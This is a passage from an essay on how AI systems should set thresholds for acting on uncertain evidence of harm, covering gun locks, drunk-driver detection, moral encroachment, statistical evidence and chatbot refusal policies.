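OpenAI now says it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that this is the company's own figure and comes without a breakdown, so outsiders cannot tell how many of these people were dangerous. The massacre alone does not prove that the old threshold was too high, because that depends on how many users wrote similar things and hurt nobody. But a referral harms an innocent person far less than a locked gun harms a defender, so by the formula a referral should require much less certainty, and demanding signs of *imminent* planning was probably too strict.

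### The drunk driver's car

In the gun proposal, Bringsjord and colleagues say that AI can already stop drunk drivers, who they note were involved in more than 10,000 deaths in the United States in 2017. In the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act of 2021, Congress told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration to issue a rule by November 2024 requiring new cars to detect impaired drivers and prevent or limit their driving. A car may detect impairment by monitoring how the person drives, by measuring blood alcohol without any action by the driver, or both. The agency asked the public for information at the start of 2024 but missed the deadline for a final rule. The Act gives carmakers at least two years after a rule to comply, so no new American car had to have such a system as of October 2026.

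A blood-alcohol sensor measures the driver's body, not his intentions, and the base rate is much higher than for a gun detector. Suppose one driver in 200 is over the limit and the sensor is as accurate as the detector above. In 200,000 trips, it would stop 990 drunk drivers and 199 sober ones, or about five correct blocks for each mistake.

Even so, if Americans took 500 million car trips a day, a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent would strand nearly half a million sober people daily. Most would only be delayed, but someone fleeing a wildfire or a violent partner could die. A system that only limited the car's speed would have a smaller L_false, so it could act on weaker evidence.

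### Do the stakes change what a machine may believe?

So far, the stakes have affected only what the machine should do. Some philosophers think they also affect what it is reasonable to *believe*, a view called moral encroachment. In a much-discussed case, the historian John Hope Franklin was hosting a dinner at his club in Washington when a woman handed him her coat check and told him to fetch her coat. Nearly all the other black men in the building were staff, so the statistics may well have supported her belief that he was too, but it still seems that she should not have formed it.

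Sarah Moss argues in *Moral Encroachment* (2018) that the moral features of an opinion can affect whether a person is justified in holding it. On her view, someone who forms a belief about an individual from statistics about a group should often keep in mind that the individual may be an exception, and doesn't know the belief is true until they have ruled that out. Renée Jorgensen Bolinger argues in a 2020 paper that accepting a racial generalisation about an individual requires stronger evidence, because a mistake risks harming him and many such mistakes together do serious damage. Rima Basu argues in *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs* (2019) that a belief can itself wrong a person, even if nobody acts on it.

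Critics reply that only evidence can make a belief reasonable. Georgi Gardiner argues that racist beliefs are usually faulty by ordinary standards of evidence, because the believer ignores other information about the person, so we can criticise them without making belief depend on morality. Critics can also say that the stakes should affect the decision rather than the belief. The woman at the club could have thought it probable that Franklin was on the staff and still asked him first, because asking is easy and a mistake is insulting.

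The threshold formula fits the critics' view, since L_false and L_miss affect when the machine acts but leave p alone. If moral encroachment is right, then whether the machine meets the gun proposal's requirement depends on what it can do with its belief. At 0.84, it might be reasonable to believe that the man is an attacker if the machine can only alert a guard, but not if it can lock his gun. Either theory can produce the same decision about the lock. They come apart over a machine that only keeps records. On Basu's view, labelling an innocent boy as a gunman may wrong him even if no police come, though it is unclear whether this applies to a machine's records as well as to people's beliefs. (Allen is black, and his grandfather asked whether racial bias had played a part in the alert.)

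In the car park, moral encroachment also gives less protection than it seems to. If the machine needs unusually strong evidence to believe ill of the man with the gun, it should need the same to believe ill of the other person. But if one of them is the attacker and the other is his victim, doubting the first man's guilt means suspecting the second, so a presumption in favour of both doesn't help the machine decide which of them is the attacker.

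### Evidence about groups

Purely statistical evidence raises a related puzzle. In a version of an example by the legal scholar Charles Nesson, 24 of the 25 prisoners in a yard join in killing a guard, and nobody can tell which one took no part. The probability that any given prisoner is guilty is 0.96, but most people think a court should not convict him on that alone. Yet the same court might convict on the word of an eyewitness who is right less than 96% of the time.

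Judith Thomson suggested in 1986 that good evidence must have a suitable causal connection to the accused person's act. A guilty prisoner's act causes the witness to say that she saw him, whereas the proportion of guilty prisoners does not depend on his guilt in that way. David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher proposed in 2012 that evidence should be sensitive to the truth. If the prisoner were innocent, the witness would probably not have accused him, but the ratio would still make his guilt look 96 per cent likely.

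The machine has both kinds of evidence in the car park. The man followed the other person, which is evidence about him in particular, because a defender probably wouldn't have done that. The starting figure of 0.20 is a statistic about other men. The machine can't leave it out, because if it ignored base rates it would mistake a thousand false alarms for real gunmen.

But a machine that uses such figures may treat two men differently for the same behaviour. Suppose the prior for attack is 0.20 for men who live in one district and 0.05 for men in another. One man from each district raises his gun and follows his opponent. The machine's estimate rises to 0.84 for the first man and about 0.53 for the second. With a threshold of 0.6, it disarms only the first. If both are defenders, the first may die because of attacks by other men in his district.

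Statistics may have some place in the machine's decision because it is preventing harm, not punishing anyone. If the 25 prisoners were walking towards a second guard, it would be reasonable to lock the gate on all of them, including the innocent one, because he would lose little. Convicting him, however, would blame him for something he did not do. Locking a gun is not a conviction, but it can harm a defender much more than the locked gate would harm the prisoner. A designer could use one prior for everyone in the same kind of situation and let only a person's own conduct change it. The machine would lose some accuracy, but it would not disarm anyone because of where he lives.

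### Judging the answer instead of the person

Developers of AI assistants have a similar difficulty, since a chatbot can rarely check why someone is asking a question. A question about how much energy it takes to ignite a firework may come from a hobbyist or from someone building a bomb. Models trained to refuse harmful requests had to either answer in full or refuse, based on a guess about the person's intent.

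In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), OpenAI describes training that judges the model's answer instead of the user's intent. It penalises answers that break the safety rules, more heavily if the possible harm is severe, and rewards other answers for being helpful. The model can then explain general principles or safety precautions to both the hobbyist and the bomber and leave out the details that only the bomber needs. OpenAI reports that this made its models safer and more helpful, especially on questions whose answers have both innocent and harmful uses. These results come from the company's own tests, and someone still has to judge which details are dangerous.

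Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, asks the model to imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message in the same context, and to choose the best way to respond to all of them. Some information is so dangerous that Claude should withhold it even if only one person in a thousand, or in a million, would misuse it. Claude may give other information even if most of the people asking mean harm, because they could do little damage with it.

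This uses the threshold formula, but p is now the proportion of senders who would misuse the answer, not the probability that this particular sender would. If withholding an answer causes each honest person a loss of one unit and answering a malicious one causes a loss of 999, the model should refuse when more than one sender in a thousand is malicious. It needs to estimate who asks such questions, but it doesn't need to know any one person's intentions.

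Both companies give some weight to intentions. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude may refuse an otherwise harmless request if the person makes clear that he means to hurt someone. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI announced in October 2026 that if a user's recent chats show warning signs of violence, ChatGPT will be more cautious with information that could be misused. The announced changes also include giving less detail about past mass attacks, whatever a user's age or reason for asking.

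Only part of this works for a gun guard. An assistant can give a hobbyist most of what he wants while withholding what a bomber needs, but a gun guard can't allow a partial shot that would save a defender and be useless to an attacker. It can still try milder responses first, such as a warning or a call for help, because they do little harm if it is wrong. But if it has to either lock the gun or leave it alone, and it treats everyone who raises a gun the same way, it is back to following the substitute rules, which either miss attackers or disarm defenders.
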